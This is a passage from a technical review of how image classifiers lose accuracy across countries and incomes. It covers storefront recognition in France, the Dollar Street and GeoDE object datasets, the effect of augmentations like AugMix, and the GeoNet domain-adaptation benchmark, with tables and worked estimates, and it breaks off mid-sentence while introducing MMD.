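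Recognising storefronts is hard even without a change of country. *Large Scale Business Discovery from Street Level Imagery* (2015), on finding storefronts in Street View, notes that the boundary of a business is difficult to define, so a box may include a neighbour's sign or cut off part of the shop's own. *Semantic Clustering for Robust Fine-Grained Scene Recognition* (2016), which introduced an earlier dataset of 18 kinds of store, notes that different kinds can look very similar while stores of one kind vary widely.

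The training set contains 200,000 storefronts from the United States, Mexico and Canada, all photographed in 2019 with a newer camera system. The in-distribution test set has 10,000 more such images. Four other test sets each change one thing: the year to 2018, the year to 2017, the camera system to an older one, or the country to France. The team describes these as sets of 10,000 images, although the older-camera set has 8,195 and the French set has 9,788.

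The team trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, then with each of four augmentations. The table shows the error rates as percentages. Its last column is the French error minus the in-distribution test error, which equals the accuracy drop in percentage points.

| Training | In-distribution | Older camera | 2017 | 2018 | France | Drop in France (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.2 | 28.6 | 27.7 | 28.3 | 56.7 | 29.5 |
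| Speckle noise | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.2 | 29.5 | 57.4 | 28.9 |
| Style transfer | 29.9 | 31.3 | 30.2 | 31.2 | 59.3 | 29.4 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 31.3 | 59.1 | 28.6 |
| AugMix | 26.6 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.7 | 55.4 | 28.8 |

The baseline's error roughly doubles in France but rises by only 0.5 to 1.4 points when the year or camera changes. With test sets of this size, each error rate has a standard error of about half a point, so some of the small increases may be due to chance, but the French increase is far too large for that. The team thought French storefronts and buildings looked noticeably different but found no conspicuous and consistent sign of the year or the camera, which might explain why the results differ so much.

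However, the year and camera tests may be too easy. A bakery that a Street View car passed in 2017 was probably still a bakery in 2019 and looked much the same. The dataset's description mentions no rule to keep shops in the training set out of the test sets. *OpenFACADES* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of building photographs from seven cities, did have such a rule, because a model can do well on a building in its training set without having learned anything general. If some shops appear in both the training and the test images here, every North American error rate is too low, and part of the drop in France occurs because the shops are new to the network, not because they are French.

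### What the augmentations changed

AugMix had the lowest error on all five test sets. It lowered the baseline's error by 0.6 points on the in-distribution test in North America and by 1.3 points in France, a real if small benefit. But it removed nearly the same share of the baseline's errors in both places, 2.2% in North America and 2.3% in France. As in the earlier example with two designs, that alone is enough to shrink the drop a little, so these figures are not evidence that AugMix dealt with anything specific to France.

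DeepAugment has the smallest drop, 28.6 points, yet it is one of the two worst choices for France. Compared with the baseline, its error is 3.3 points higher on the in-distribution test and 2.4 points higher in France:

$$(59.1-56.7)-(30.5-27.2)=2.4-3.3=-0.9 .$$

The drop is 0.9 points smaller only because the network got worse by more in North America than in France. A program that picked one of the 20 categories at random would have no drop, but it would be wrong about 95% of the time in both places.

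Speckle noise and style transfer also raised the French error, by 0.7 and 2.6 points. Three of the four augmentations therefore made the French error worse, although all four had reduced errors on ImageNet-R. The storefront results don't include the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, which did best on ImageNet-R. It might have done better than AugMix alone, but DeepAugment's storefront results give little reason to expect that.

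Oddly, DeepAugment and style transfer made the network worse even on North American storefronts, although DeepAugment had slightly lowered the error on ordinary ImageNet photographs, from 23.9% to 23.3%. The paper does not discuss the difference. Perhaps storefront classifiers depend on lettering and logos, which brushwork and smears can destroy while leaving the rest of the building recognisable. AugMix would preserve more of the lettering because it blends each altered picture with the original. This explanation fits the order of the results, but it is a guess, and four augmentations are too few to test it.

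### Texture, or augmentation that is too narrow

The team offers two explanations for augmentation's small effect in France. One is that augmentation mainly counters texture bias, so it does little where texture isn't the problem. The other is that existing augmentations are not diverse enough to capture differences in meaning and design, such as building architecture.

The texture explanation depends on what differs between the two places. The paper's introduction states that the storefront dataset does not alter texture, but the paper reports no measurement of this, and French streets could easily differ in stone, plaster and paint as well as in building shape. The results give the claim some indirect support. If unfamiliar textures had caused many of the French errors, style transfer should have helped more in France than in North America, but it raised the error by about the same amount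 in both (2.6 and 2.7 points). That reasoning works only if style transfer made the network less dependent on storefront texture. It had that effect on ImageNet objects, but the team did not check whether it did for storefronts.

Both explanations could be true, since a method can counter texture bias and also be too narrow. An augmentation that changes architecture could help distinguish them. Suppose a program redrew the training images with different windows, doors, rooflines and shopfront layouts, but kept the surface materials, the sign and the type of business the same. Training on the redrawn images should lower the error in France much more than in North America if existing augmentations are merely too narrow, but should make little difference if augmentation works only by countering texture bias.

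A failure would be hard to interpret on its own, because architecture might not have caused the errors. The same program should therefore also redraw some North American test images. If an ordinary network labels the originals correctly and the redrawn versions wrongly, architecture does affect its predictions. Repeating the test that Geirhos and colleagues used on ImageNet objects, but with storefronts whose shape and texture suggest different businesses, would also show whether style transfer had changed which of the two the network relies on.

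### What else changes with the country

Although the record shows only one change between the in-distribution test and the French one, the streets differ in many ways. The language of the signs, the mix of businesses, the quality of the map listings and the performance of the detector that cropped the storefronts may all differ. The 29.5-point difference includes the combined effect of all of these.

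The experiment doesn't include a model trained on French storefronts, so it cannot separate the effect of changing region from the difficulty of the French images. If such a model also had an error of 27.2% in France, AugMix would have closed about 4% of the gap. If French storefronts are harder and the model could only reach 42%, the same 1.3 points would be about 9%. Both shares are small, but the gap left for other methods to close would be much larger in the first case. The team had nearly 10,000 labelled French storefronts and could have trained on half of them for a rough comparison. Another set of labelled French images existed but was not directly suitable, because its 16 categories are land uses such as education and religion. *Understanding urban landuse from the above and ground perspectives* (2019) combined Street View pictures of 5,941 places in and around Paris with labels from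 the volunteer-maintained map OpenStreetMap, and tested the resulting model on Nantes.

Wrong labels are unlikely to explain most of the drop. Under the assumptions of the earlier label noise example, about 40% of the French labels would have to be wrong to lower the baseline's accuracy from 72.8% to the 43.3% found in France, which is hard to believe. But smaller amounts of noise still matter when comparing methods or estimating the size of the drop. If 5% of the French labels were wrong, they would account for 3.6 percentage points, more than any augmentation changed the French error.

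Prior shift could explain much more. The paper gives neither the number of images in each category nor any error rates by category. Suppose that the network is right about 90% of the images in some easy categories and 47% of those in the others, wherever the images come from. If the easy categories make up 60% of the North American test, accuracy there is

$$0.6\times90+0.4\times47=72.8\%,$$

which is the baseline's actual figure. If they make up only 20% of the French test, accuracy falls to 55.6%. More than 17 points would then have disappeared without any change in how a gas station or a bakery looks. These numbers are invented, but the effect itself is plausible. *UnderOneFacade* (2026) tested models that divide laser scans of buildings into parts such as doors and windows, training them in Europe and testing them in Asia, then the other way round. The two training sets were of similar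 size, yet the models lost more in one direction than in the other, and the analysis traces this to how common the different parts were in each place.

Losses can also depend heavily on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. In *From Geometry to Function* (2026), the best of seven models for laser-scanned facades lost 29.5 points when trained on one dataset and tested on another, but only one point in the reverse direction. The paper attributes this to several likely causes, including different labelling conventions, and does not treat it as evidence that one training set gives more robust models. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tested only the shift from North America to France, and the loss in the other direction might be much smaller or much larger.

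The role of sign text is especially hard to judge. A network that had learned the look of the word "bakery" would get no help from "boulangerie". However, some training images come from Mexico, where signs are mostly in Spanish, and some may come from Quebec, where they are mostly in French. The paper doesn't report how many images came from each country, so French words may have been rare or common in training. Covering the lettering in both test sets and measuring how much each error rate rises would be a simple test of how much the network relies on text. The review *Towards General Urban Monitoring with Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists a system that treats text and building as separate sources of evidence, combining the text in a street photograph with features of the facade to predict how people use buildings in four Indian cities. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and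 recall, was 0.84, though on only 539 images.

### One network, and a claim about larger ones

All the storefront results come from ResNet-50. The paper concludes that larger models and augmentation helped little with geographic shift, but the team did not test a larger model on the storefronts. The paper's summary of which methods helped on which dataset leaves the storefront entry blank for larger models, for self-attention (layers that relate distant parts of an image) and for initial training on more data. Basart's doctoral thesis, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), repeats the sentence about larger models and has the same blanks. The team tested a larger network on its photographs of clothes, but that experiment did not vary the country.

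A larger model might have helped. On ImageNet-R, moving from ResNet-50 to the 152-layer ResNet-152 lowered the error by 5.2 points, nearly as much as DeepAugment did. Different pretraining might also have helped. *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions* (2025) compared methods on satellite images from different parts of the world. Recent techniques designed to carry over to new regions did poorly, while ordinary training combined with CLIP, a network trained on web images and their captions, was highly competitive. Satellite images are a different problem from storefronts, and Richards and colleagues still found large regional differences in models trained on captions. Even so, a ResNet-50 result from 2020 does not show how a larger or more broadly trained network would do in France.

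Nobody can now repeat these tests on the same images. The team could keep each copy of the dataset for only 30 days, which is also why it limited the storefront experiment to augmentation. It said it could not release the data, and Basart's thesis repeated this at the end of 2021. Outsiders cannot inspect the French labels, count the categories or check whether any shop appears in both the training and test sets.

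### Later studies of buildings

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication, or any other test of a storefront classifier trained in one country and used in another. *OpenFACADES* comes closest. Liang and colleagues collected photographs from Amsterdam, Berlin, Helsinki, San Francisco, Houston, Washington and Manila, and took most of the labels from OpenStreetMap. The labels include ten building types, such as retail, hotel, office and religious, which partly overlap with the storefront categories. Further training on these images raised the building-type accuracy of a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, from 46% to 61%. The test buildings were not in the training data but came from the same seven cities.

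Liang and colleagues also tested their models on Brussels, which was not in the training set, and report that the vision-language model carried over better than conventional image classifiers. This is encouraging for newer models, but the test is milder than the one in France because three of the training cities are in Europe, and one of them, Amsterdam, has buildings somewhat like those in Brussels. The study also does not show whether augmentation helps. It added blur, noise, obstructions and changes of brightness to the test images to measure how well each model handled them, but did not compare networks trained with and without such alterations.

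*Building Age Estimation* (Dionelis, Longépé and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict when buildings were constructed, using street photographs and satellite images. The entrants trained on 15 European cities and the organisers tested them on four others. The best entry reached an average accuracy of 74% across seven construction periods with both kinds of image. The published results give no score for unseen buildings in the 15 training cities, so we don't know how much accuracy dropped in the new cities. Some teams used flips, crops and colour changes in training, but the results do not show how much these affected accuracy.

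## Household objects: Dollar Street and GeoDE

Dollar Street and GeoDE are collections of photographs of everyday objects from around the world. Unlike the storefront photographs, both are open to anyone. Dollar Street shows the contents of people's homes and gives each household's income. GeoDE has pictures of 40 kinds of object, such as stoves, fences and dustbins, from six world regions.

Most of the classifiers tested on Dollar Street and GeoDE were trained on web images from many countries, though mainly Western ones, so the tests have no single source country. Studies therefore usually measure geographic disparity, which here is nearly always the performance gap between Europe and Africa.

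### Two ways of collecting photographs

Dollar Street began as a project to help people understand everyday life at different incomes. Photographers took pictures of the same things in each home, including beds, soap, stoves and toilets. Every picture is labeled with the country and the household's monthly income, in US dollars adjusted for local prices. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used a version covering 264 homes in 54 countries. That is about five homes per country, so the result for a single country can depend on the belongings of a few families. A later release has 38,479 images.

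For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 workers, recruited through the company Appen, to take new photographs of objects from a list. Each object had to be well lit, unobstructed and in the foreground, and had to fill at least a quarter of the picture. The team rejected blurred or filtered images. The dataset has 61,940 images, which cost $1.08 each and are spread roughly evenly over 40 categories and six regions. Three or four countries supply most of the images in each region. For the Americas these are Argentina, Colombia and Mexico, so GeoDE doesn't cover the United States.

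GeoDE's rules exclude dark rooms and half-hidden objects, both of which appear in Dollar Street. People who do paid tasks on a smartphone are also unlikely to come from the very poorest households, although GeoDE doesn't record income. Regional gaps are therefore likely to be smaller on GeoDE. But the team chose categories because it expected them to look different around the world, so GeoDE probably exaggerates how much objects vary in general.

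The table gives the percentage accuracy of two models on GeoDE. CLIP, the network trained on web images and captions, picks the category whose name best fits the picture. The other model learned the GeoDE categories from ImageNet photographs of the same categories.

| Model | Europe | Americas | West Asia | Southeast Asia | East Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.8 | 84.4 | 84.0 | 81.9 | 79.9 | 78.7 |
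| ImageNet-trained | 69.9 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 67.3 | 63.3 | 62.7 |

Both models have a disparity of about 7 points, but the gap is much larger for some objects. CLIP recognised over 88% of fences in Europe but only 60% in Africa and 59% in Southeast Asia. It recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas and 67% in East Asia. To see how much of this could be due to chance, Ramaswamy and colleagues shuffled the pictures among the regions 500 times and recalculated the accuracies. In 31 of the 40 categories, at least one region's real accuracy fell outside the range that covered 95% of the shuffled results. 21 categories still had such a region under a stricter threshold that allows for testing 40 categories at once.

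Some of the errors have more to do with overlapping category names than with the images. CLIP correctly labelled only 37.3% of the dustbins, its worst result, but "waste container" is another of the 40 categories. Labelling a dustbin as a "waste container" is weak evidence that the network can't recognise one.

### Recognition services in 2019

DeVries and colleagues tested five commercial services (Microsoft Azure, Clarifai, Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and IBM Watson) and one research network on 20,455 Dollar Street pictures from 117 categories. Each system used its own set of labels, so human annotators judged whether any of its top five labels matched the Dollar Street label. If one did, the answer counted as correct.

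All six systems were more accurate on pictures from richer homes. Their accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for households with incomes under $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. Accuracy was also about 15 points higher for pictures from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. The income gap exceeded 20 points in each of 20 categories and was largest for living rooms and beds.

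All six systems misidentified soap as food in a picture from a home in Nepal with an income of $288 a month. Azure's five guesses were food, cheese, bread, cake and sandwich. For soap in a British home, two systems suggested a soap dispenser and most of the others named bathroom objects such as a sink or a faucet. The British soap had a more familiar appearance and setting, so the example mixes design shift with context shift.

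The annotators all worked in the United States, which may have influenced their judgments, although the team thought the effect was very small. A more serious problem is that some Dollar Street labels describe an object's purpose. In poor households, pictures labelled "refrigerator" may show pots used to keep things cool. A classifier that answers "pot" has recognised the object but still gets the label wrong. Refrigerators are among the 20 categories with the largest income gaps, and augmented copies of ordinary refrigerator pictures would not teach a classifier this use of the word.

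### What differs in the photographs

Gustafson, Richards and colleagues looked for the visual differences behind such errors in *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023). They hired annotators in Indonesia to compare each of about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three typical ones from the same category. The annotators marked which of 16 factors, such as pose, background, colour, texture and shape, set each picture apart, and chose about three per picture.

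Most factors were about equally common at all incomes. The exception was texture, which the annotators marked in 10.2% of pictures from low-income homes, 4.2% from middle-income homes and 2.0% from high-income homes. By region, they marked it in 7.8% of pictures from Africa and 2% from Europe.

To connect the factors with mistakes, the team calculated an error ratio for each factor $X$:

$$\text{error ratio}=\frac{P(X\mid\text{error})-P(X)}{P(X)}.$$

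A ratio of zero means that the factor is no more common among a model's errors than among all pictures, and a ratio of 1 means that it is twice as common. CLIP's ratios were 0.88 for texture, 0.76 for occlusion (something blocking the object) and 0.73 for objects that appeared unusually small. The largest ratio was for texture in low-income homes and for small objects in high-income ones. For sofas in Africa, the ratio for texture reached 7.2. The other networks, including non-convolutional ones, had similar weaknesses, so the problem with texture isn't confined to the networks in which Geirhos and colleagues found texture bias.

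Texture still cannot explain most of the income gap. CLIP's top-five accuracy, the share of pictures for which the correct label was among its top five guesses, fell by as much as 25.7 points between income groups. Only 10.2% of the low-income pictures differed in texture, so even if CLIP got all of them wrong, they would account for at most about 10 of those points.

The method is also partly circular. The "typical" pictures were mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest confidence, so a picture that looks different from them is, almost by definition, harder for such a network to classify. This would not explain why texture matters more than pose or background, but it makes the error ratios less independent of the models than they appear.

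Gustafson and colleagues found little support for two simpler explanations. Accuracy had almost no correlation with image resolution (below 0.05) and only a weak correlation with the number of training images in a category (below 0.25). They also checked whether people in different places disagreed about the labels. The Indonesian annotators had disputed 2,476 labels, about 18%, so the team showed those pictures to 79 people from six countries. Annotators from the region where a picture was taken rejected its label 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for annotators from elsewhere.

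If words like "sofa" meant different things in different regions, outsiders should have rejected more of the labels. The check shows no sign of concept shift, at least among the pictures the first annotators disputed. It does suggest ordinary label noise. If about half of the disputed labels are wrong, then roughly 9% of all labels are wrong, which is enough to matter when two training methods differ by a point or two.

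### Income and region

Poor homes in Dollar Street are concentrated in Africa and Asia, so a gap between regions may really be a gap between incomes. DeVries and colleagues repeated their test on 2,221 pictures from India alone, and accuracy still rose with income. The test can't show whether country matters at a given income.

The number of pictures in each group, as Gustafson and colleagues counted them, shows how closely the two are linked.

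| Region | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,141 | 1,443 | 280 |
| Asia | 1,362 | 8,673 | 1,424 |
| Europe | 0 | 1,443 | 1,455 |
| The Americas | 339 | 2,093 | 1,223 |

More than half of the African pictures come from low-income homes, and none of the European ones do. Suppose that a classifier is right about 90% of high-income pictures, 80% of middle-income pictures and 60% of low-income pictures, whatever the region. With the numbers in the table, its accuracy would be

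$$0.50\times80+0.50\times90=85\%$$

in Europe and

$$0.55\times60+0.37\times80+0.07\times90\approx70\%$$

in Africa. Income alone would then produce a gap of 15 points.

Part of the accuracy gap between regions remains when income is held roughly constant. In *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024) divided the Dollar Street households into four income groups and compared regions within two of them. CLIP labelled 61.1% of European and 52.5% of African pictures correctly in one group, and 51.9% and 45.2% in the other. These gaps, about 9 and 7 points, are roughly half the size of those the team usually found on Dollar Street without controlling for income.

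Income may therefore account for about half of the raw difference, though this is a rough estimate from one model. Within an income group, African homes may still be poorer on average than European ones. Dollar Street also has no European homes as poor as its poorest African ones, so nobody can separate the effects of income and region for those homes.

### Progress across 98 models

Richards and colleagues also asked whether general progress in image recognition had helped. They tested 98 models, from small ImageNet networks to versions of CLIP trained on two billion captioned images. For each test set, they plotted the models' accuracy against their accuracy on ImageNet and fitted a straight line. They call its slope the progress rate. A slope of 0.5 means a model that scores 10 points higher on ImageNet tends to score 5 points higher on the other test.

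| Test set | Overall improvement (points) | Progress rate | Rate relative to Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 18.9 | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 37.7 | 1.18 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 63.0 | 1.37 | 2.6 |
| ObjectNet | 51.8 | 1.46 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 73.4 | 1.50 | 2.8 |

ImageNet-V2 is a second test set of ordinary photographs, ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and places. Models improved on all three at more than twice the rate they did on Dollar Street. Their improvement on GeoDE was in between, at 33.5 points overall.

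The Dollar Street rate is probably too low, however, because of how the team scored the ImageNet networks. These networks can only output ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so each Dollar Street label needs an ImageNet equivalent, and many of the equivalents are poor. For example, "rocking chair" counts as the correct answer for "armchair", and "medicine cabinet" for "medication". When the team retrained just the last layer of one ImageNet network on Dollar Street's labels, its accuracy rose from 23.5% to 76.8%. This jump suggests that the network could already tell many of the objects apart but had no suitable label for them.

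The equivalents can also be unfair to particular regions. "Roof" becomes "tile roof", "doing dishes" becomes "dishwasher" and "washing clothes/cleaning" becomes "washing machine". A network will then be marked wrong on photos of a metal roof or of washing by hand, even if it recognizes them correctly. These mismatches cannot be the only cause of the disparities, because the CLIP models used the original labels and had large disparities too. The best CLIP model had a disparity of 17.0 points on Dollar Street and 6.5 on GeoDE, compared with averages of 14.5 and 5.0 for the ResNets.

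On Dollar Street, the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa grew from 5.4 points for the weakest models to 19.1 for the strongest. Accuracy rose in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe. On GeoDE, the regions improved at similar rates and the gap stayed the same. Models with more parameters or more training images did not have smaller gaps on either collection, although the results varied too much to establish a trend.

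The Dollar Street trend may be less alarming than it looks, because a model with low accuracy everywhere can't have a large gap between regions. If accuracy in Africa were always half of that in Europe, the gap would still grow from 5 to 19 percentage points as accuracy in Europe rose from 10% to 38%.

Before its last layer was retrained, the network mentioned above had a reported average accuracy of 23.5% and a gap of 17.1 points between Europe and Africa. If that average was about halfway between the two regions' accuracies, the network scored about 32% in Europe and 15% in Africa, a ratio of roughly two. If that ratio stayed constant, accuracy would rise twice as fast in Europe as in Africa, which is close to what the team found. The gap could therefore have widened mostly because overall accuracy rose. The wider gap still matters to users, because stronger models add more correct answers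 in Europe than in Africa.

Newer results point the same way for income. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, a preprint from September, tested 27 ImageNet networks on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures. Their aim was to predict how well a network copes with unfamiliar images by using source images only. They measured how much a network's output probabilities differ between two pictures of the same category (on average $SV$) and between two pictures of different categories ($AV$), and combined the two as

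$$\mathrm{STAMP}=1-\frac{SV}{AV}.$$

The score is close to 1 if a network's output depends almost entirely on the category. Networks with higher scores were nearly always more accurate on Dollar Street. The rank correlation between score and accuracy was 0.940 overall, 0.873 for high-income homes, and 0.777 for low-income homes.

Mahbub and Biswas found that networks with higher scores also had larger gaps, in points, between high-income and low-income homes (a correlation of 0.752). The relative gap didn't grow with the score. It tended to shrink, but the correlation of −0.378 falls just short of the usual threshold for significance with 27 networks. Better networks therefore seem to raise scores by about the same proportion in all income groups. However, the pictures came from homes with incomes between $210 and $1,841 a month, which leaves out the poorest households.

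None of this establishes why the gaps exist, but the most obvious explanation is the geographic skew of the training images. Richards and colleagues estimated the skew of LAION, a large web collection used to train many CLIP models, by finding which Dollar Street pictures its images most resembled. Nearly 60% were closest to pictures from Europe or the Americas, and matches with Europe were 2.24 times as common as matches with Africa, though resemblance is a crude guide to where a photograph was taken. In a more direct test, they fine-tuned an ImageNet network on equally sized sets of Dollar Street pictures with different proportions of Western images. The Europe–Africa gap roughly doubled as the Western share rose from 50% to 100%.

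### Five methods on ResNet-50

Richards and colleagues then tested whether common robustness methods reduce the disparity. They downloaded ResNet-50 models that other researchers had trained, one for each method. "Deep AugMix" combines DeepAugment and AugMix, and "texture debiased" is the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted pictures. Anti-aliasing changes the network itself, so it is not an augmentation. It smooths the signals inside the network so that a small shift of the picture has less effect on the output. The disparity columns give the change from the baseline in parentheses, and the last column is average accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

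| Method | Disparity, GeoDE (points) | Disparity, Dollar Street (points) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Other ImageNet tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.96 | 15.16 | 76.34 | 30.28 |
| AugMix | 3.10 (−1.86) | 14.22 (−0.94) | 77.53 | 32.51 |
| Deep AugMix | 5.22 (+0.26) | 13.53 (−1.63) | 76.73 | 32.92 |
| Texture debiased | 4.70 (−0.26) | 16.20 (+1.04) | 76.73 | 31.13 |
| CutMix | 4.38 (−0.58) | 16.10 (+0.94) | 78.58 | 29.43 |
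| Anti-aliased | 5.54 (+0.58) | 13.46 (−1.70) | 77.41 | 30.09 |

AugMix is the only method that narrowed the gap on both collections. It removed more than a third of the gap on GeoDE but only 6% of the much larger gap on Dollar Street, where Deep AugMix and anti-aliasing both removed more. Each of the other four methods narrowed the gap on one collection and widened it on the other.

That pattern is about what chance would produce. If every method were equally likely to raise or lower the disparity on each collection, independently, it would have a one-in-four chance of lowering both. The probability that at least one of five methods did so would be

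$$1-\left(\tfrac34\right)^5\approx 76\%.$$

GeoDE has about 10,000 pictures per region, so at an accuracy of around 65% the standard error of a Europe–Africa gap is about 0.7 points. On Dollar Street, with the numbers of European and African pictures counted earlier and an accuracy of around 30%, it is about 1.1 points. The change in the gap from one network to another should have a roughly similar uncertainty. AugMix's 1.86-point reduction of the gap on GeoDE is therefore probably more than sampling noise, but its 0.94-point reduction on Dollar Street could easily be noise. The Dollar Street figures are even less certain because pictures from the same home tend to resemble each other.

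Besides sampling noise, the comparison has only one network per method, and even two networks trained the same way would differ somewhat in their disparities. The team also used finished networks, which may differ in ways unrelated to the method, such as length of training. A fair test would train several networks with AugMix and several without, keep everything else the same, and report the spread.

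The published results also leave out the accuracy in each region, so it's unclear whether AugMix raised accuracy in Africa or lowered it in Europe. A rise in Africa seems more likely, since the AugMix network was more accurate than the baseline on ImageNet. All six networks were scored with the rough ImageNet equivalents, so some of the 15-point gap on Dollar Street comes from labels like "tile roof" and "dishwasher", where better recognition would not help.

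AugMix also had the lowest error of the four augmentations on storefronts in France. Its small advantages in two different experiments make it a reasonable default among these methods, but neither experiment suggests that it can remove most of a geographic gap.

Gustafson and colleagues also tested texture debiasing on the pictures that their annotators had marked for texture. They compared the debiased network with an ordinary ResNet-50, again counting the top five answers. With debiasing, accuracy on the marked pictures rose from 25.2% to 29.3% in low-income homes, from 18.6% to 21.6% in Africa and from 24.4% to 25.0% in Asia. Over all pictures it rose from 32.2% to 33.0%. Such gains would be expected if unfamiliar surfaces cause some of the errors and training on repainted pictures makes a network less dependent on surfaces.

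But the marked pictures are too few for this to make much difference. They are 10.2% of the low-income pictures, so a gain of 4.1 points on them raises accuracy in low-income homes by only about 0.4 points. By the counts above, there are at most about 390 of them, so the gain is about 16 more correct answers. In the tests by Richards and colleagues, the texture-debiased network had a slightly smaller Europe–Africa gap than the baseline on GeoDE and a larger one on Dollar Street. Its ImageNet accuracy of 76.73% suggests that it is the version Geirhos and colleagues trained for a final round on ordinary photographs, which may have restored some of its reliance on texture.

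## Scenes and objects: adapting with unlabelled images from the new region

Standard augmentation uses only the source photographs. Photographs from the target region are often easy to collect but expensive to label. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a network on labelled source images and unlabelled target images together, so the training data includes the target region's unfamiliar kitchens and mailboxes. Kalluri and colleagues used their GeoNet benchmark to test whether this helps when the country changes.

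### Building GeoNet

GeoNet's two main parts are GeoPlaces, with 205 kinds of scene, and GeoImNet, with 600 kinds of object. To build GeoPlaces, the team took Places-205, an existing collection of labelled scenes, and looked up the GPS positions of its Flickr pictures. This gave about 190,000 American pictures but only 27,000 Asian ones.

The team kept the 27,000 images as the Asian test set and collected a new Asian training set about the same size as the American one. They searched Flickr for the category names in English and in translations into Hindi, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. They included a picture if it was taken in Asia and its tags matched exactly one category. That category became the training label, whereas people labelled the test images by hand.

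GeoImNet comes from WebVision, a collection of Flickr search results for ImageNet category names. It includes only categories with at least 20 pictures in each region, and leaves out pictures whose tags matched several categories and training pictures nearly identical to test pictures. Every test picture was checked by hand. An earlier version had 100 more categories, many of them ambiguous, such as "prey" and "flash". Removing those categories raised accuracy in both regions, but the drop from the United States to Asia grew slightly, from 16.9 to 19.4 points, so ambiguous categories do not explain it.

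"Asia" here mostly means Japan, India, Korea, China and Taiwan, which supply a large share of the Asian pictures. Flickr has few pictures from many poorer countries.

### Accuracy in each region

The team trained one ResNet-50 on each region's pictures, starting from ImageNet weights, and tested each model on both regions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Dataset | Training region | Tested in the United States | Tested in Asia |
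|---|---|---|---|
| GeoPlaces | United States | 56.35 | 36.27 |
| GeoPlaces | Asia | 21.03 | 49.63 |
| GeoImNet | United States | 56.35 | 36.98 |
| GeoImNet | Asia | 40.43 | 60.37 |

Some categories, such as train station and subway station, are very similar, so the team also reported top-five accuracy. The US-trained network's top-five accuracy on GeoPlaces still dropped from 85.2% to 63.3%, so confusion between similar categories is not the main problem.

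The Asia-trained networks make it possible to separate the change of region from the difficulty of the test, as in the earlier formula. For the US-trained networks, the drops on GeoPlaces and GeoImNet split into

$$20.08=6.72+13.36\qquad\text{and}\qquad 19.37=-4.02+23.39.$$

The first number in each sum is the part of the drop due to harder test pictures, and the second is the part due to the change of region. About two thirds of the GeoPlaces drop comes from the change of region. On GeoImNet, a network trained on Asian pictures is more accurate on Asian test pictures than a network trained on American pictures is on American ones, so the loss from changing region is larger than the total drop.

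The tag-based labels probably make the GeoPlaces figure too low. Somebody might tag a photograph "kitchen" because it shows a meal, and a network trained on such labels will score lower on carefully labelled pictures. With cleaner labels, the Asia-trained network would probably score above 49.63%, which would increase the part due to region. Labelling may also help explain why the Asia-trained network classifies only 21.03% of American scenes correctly. On GeoImNet, where the training labels for both regions come from the web, the drops in the two directions are almost equal.

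Kalluri and colleagues also collected 8,358 African test pictures for the GeoPlaces categories. The US-trained network classified 32.2% of them correctly, and the Asia-trained network 26.8%. We can't tell how hard this test is without a network trained on African pictures for comparison.

### What might explain the drop

To see how much prior shift matters, the team made smaller versions of both datasets with about 200 to 300 images per category, leaving out the roughly one quarter of categories that had too few images. The drop from the United States to Asia shrank from 20.1 to 12.9 points on GeoPlaces and from 19.4 to 15.4 points on GeoImNet. Taken at face value, differences in category frequency account for about a third of the first drop and a fifth of the second.

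These shares are rough, because the balanced versions also have fewer categories and a different number of training images. The drop also shrank in different ways on the two datasets. On GeoPlaces, accuracy on Asian pictures rose by 6.3 points, which fits the idea that the network had learned the American category frequencies. On GeoImNet it rose by only 0.3 points, and the drop shrank mostly because accuracy on American pictures fell by 3.6 points.

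Kalluri and colleagues then sorted the GeoImNet categories into nine groups. Food, such as bottled water and ice cream, had the smallest drop. The drops were large for animals and for the "equipment" and "object" groups, which include candles, brooms and sewing machines. They attribute the large drops to design shift in the manufactured things and context shift in the animals, since a species looks much the same everywhere but lives in different surroundings. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much the design or surroundings of each group differ. Animal categories could also contain different breeds or species in the two regions, which would be a kind of design shift.

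Saliency maps made with Grad-CAM show examples of both problems. In a picture of an Asian kitchen, the map highlighted the background, and the US-trained network labelled the picture "art studio". In another picture, the map correctly highlighted an oil lamp, but the network called it a bouquet. Ignoring the background would have prevented the first error but not the second. A few chosen pictures can't show which kind of error is more common.

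The team also tried to separate objects from backgrounds across the whole dataset by outlining the objects with an object detector, averaging the network's features inside and outside the outlines, and plotting the results in two dimensions. American and Asian pictures overlapped little for both object and background features. But the detector was trained on COCO, a mainly American collection, which the team acknowledges makes the comparison less fair. The object features also contain some background, because each feature in a ResNet-50 draws on a wide area of the picture.

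### How the methods use unlabelled images

Most adaptation methods try to give source and target images similar features. An image's features, again written $\varphi(x)$, are the numbers that go into the network's final layer. If American and Asian mailboxes have similar features, the final layer should classify both correctly, even though it was trained with labels only for the American ones.

Distribution matching measures the distance between the two sets of features and adds it to the training loss. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

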